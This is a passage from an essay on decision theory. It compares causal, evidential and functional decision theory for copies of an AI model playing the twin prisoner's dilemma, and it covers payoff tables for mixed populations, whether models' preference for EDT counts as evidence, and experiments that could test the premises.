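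Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd to separate rational action from the disposition it is rational to have. A CDT agent would pay for a chance to bind itself in advance, whereas an FDT agent has no need to pay because it already acts as it would have bound itself to act. They think a theory is flawed if its own followers would want to avoid acting on it. A causal theorist can answer that people often have reason to want a disposition that will sometimes make them act badly. For example, someone might want a reputation for taking revenge without thinking that revenge is sensible once the harm is done.

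*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, an essay from July 2026, offers a compromise. It treats the advice of theories like FDT as a way of cooperating with one's past self, which makes that advice an addition to decision theory rather than part of it. This account fits a person who once resolved to take one box in Newcomb's problem better than it fits an instance of a model, because the instance never made a resolution. Its developer trained the policy into it, perhaps without thinking about twins.

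A developer who wants copies to cooperate doesn't have to build an FDT agent. Schwarz says that for a world like ours he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others, since such an agent cooperates with its twin without unusual reasoning. He also points out that the best design depends on the agent's environment. If someone offered FDT agents bad choices and everyone else good ones, an engineer would be wise to avoid FDT.

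### When cooperators meet defectors

The developer's payoff of 1 + p assumes that each instance always meets a copy. Suppose instead that instances of two models meet at random in a large population and can't tell whom they are facing. Instances of company A's model, which always cooperates, make up a share x of the population. The rest are instances of company B's model, which always defects. A's instances earn an average of 2x, and B's earn 3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x. B's instances therefore earn 1 point more on average, whatever the value of x. The last column of the table shows what A's instances would earn if company A made its model defect.

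| A's share of the population | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | A's payoff after switching to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

With a share of 80%, company A does better by keeping its cooperative model, even though the defectors around it are much richer. If B's developer asked A's why its model wasn't rich, A's developer could reply, as the causal theorist does, that B's instances did better because they met more cooperators from another company, and that A's instances would not gain by copying them. Comparing the wealth of two groups can therefore mislead either side.

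Company B has no reason to switch either. If B's model also cooperated, everybody would earn 2, which is less than the 2.6 that B's instances get by exploiting A's. With a share of 30%, on the other hand, company A should make its model defect. More generally, if an instance meets a copy with probability x and otherwise meets a player that cooperates with probability q, its average payoff is:

1 + (2x − 1)p + 2(1 − x)q

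Raising p helps only if x is above one half. EDT gives an individual instance the same threshold if the copies use no randomness and the instance doesn't know its own policy. An instance that follows CDT defects at every value of x.

The result would change if A's instances could reliably identify one another and cooperated only among themselves. With an 80% share, they would average 1.8 and B's would average 1. The simulated FDT agents that spread through a population of defectors used a signal to recognize one another, and a defector that could imitate the signal would regain the advantage.

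A developer can use experiments to find out whether a cooperative policy earns a higher average payoff against the opponents its model meets. The answer could change with the model's market share. It would be strange if the rational response to an exact copy also depended on market share, so these averages are a poor guide to what an instance should do once it knows who its opponent is.

### Whether capable models' opinions count as evidence

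If payoffs can't settle the dispute, the judgement of good reasoners might help. Kundu and colleagues, discussing how similar agents should act, cite the finding that more capable models tend to agree with EDT more often. People who can't evaluate a medical question sensibly give weight to agreement among doctors. Perhaps agreement among models that answer nearly every technical question about decision theory correctly deserves some weight too.

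Doctors' agreement is persuasive partly because doctors see whether their patients recover and can learn from the results. The twin prisoner's dilemma has no established answer to check a model's judgment against, so a model can't build up a record of being right about it. Skill at working out what each theory recommends is relevant, but human specialists have it too, and most of them would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who counts the models' opinions as expert testimony has to explain why those opinions should outweigh the specialists'.

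Agreement among several models is also strong evidence only if they formed their opinions independently. Suppose that a model is 60% likely to favour the correct theory and 40% likely to favour the wrong one. One model's opinion then multiplies the odds in favour of its theory by 1.5, and ten independent opinions would multiply them by about 58 (1.5¹⁰). But ten opinions absorbed from the same texts, or a thousand answers from copies of a single model, provide only about as much evidence as one opinion.

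The main debunking argument also rests on shared texts, which could explain the opinion even if it were false. People who reject CDT have written a great deal online about Newcomb's problem. If reading this material would lead a model to favour EDT or FDT whether or not the theory was correct, the model's preference is no evidence for the theory. Training on games can also change a model's opinion without giving it a new argument, as happened with Kimi.

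The debunking argument is limited because showing where an opinion came from doesn't show that it is false. Human decision theorists learned from particular teachers and books too, and few people would dismiss all their opinions for that reason. The argument also doesn't explain the trend with capability.

Researchers could test part of the explanation by training models of different sizes on text that never discusses decision theory, then teaching them the theories neutrally. If the trend disappeared, that would strongly support the debunking argument. If it survived, better reasoners would seem to find the case against CDT more convincing through their own reasoning, which would be modest evidence for that case. At present the trend is weak evidence at most. A new argument from a model would be more useful than knowing which theory the model favors, because philosophers could examine the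 argument without trusting the model.

### Premises that experiments can test

Several premises of the dispute are ordinary claims about how models behave:

| Premise | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Copies choose alike | Run many pairs and count the matches |
| One copy's choice is evidence about the other's, even when the policy is known | Check whether copies match more often than separate draws from that policy would |
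| Changing the shared weights changes both copies' choices | Edit the weights and run both copies again |
| A cooperative policy earns more | Measure payoffs against the mix of opponents the model meets |
| The model wants only its own points | Tell it the other player's move, or have it play a fixed script |
| Models favour EDT because of what they have read | Train models with and without the relevant texts |

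Even if causal theorists and their critics agreed on the result of every one of these tests, they would still disagree about whether a player comparing its options should hold its copy's move fixed or let it vary with its own move. They would also disagree about whether a cooperator with a cooperating copy faced the same choice as a defector with a defecting copy, and about whether a developer's reasons for choosing a cooperative policy are also reasons for an instance to cooperate once the game has begun.
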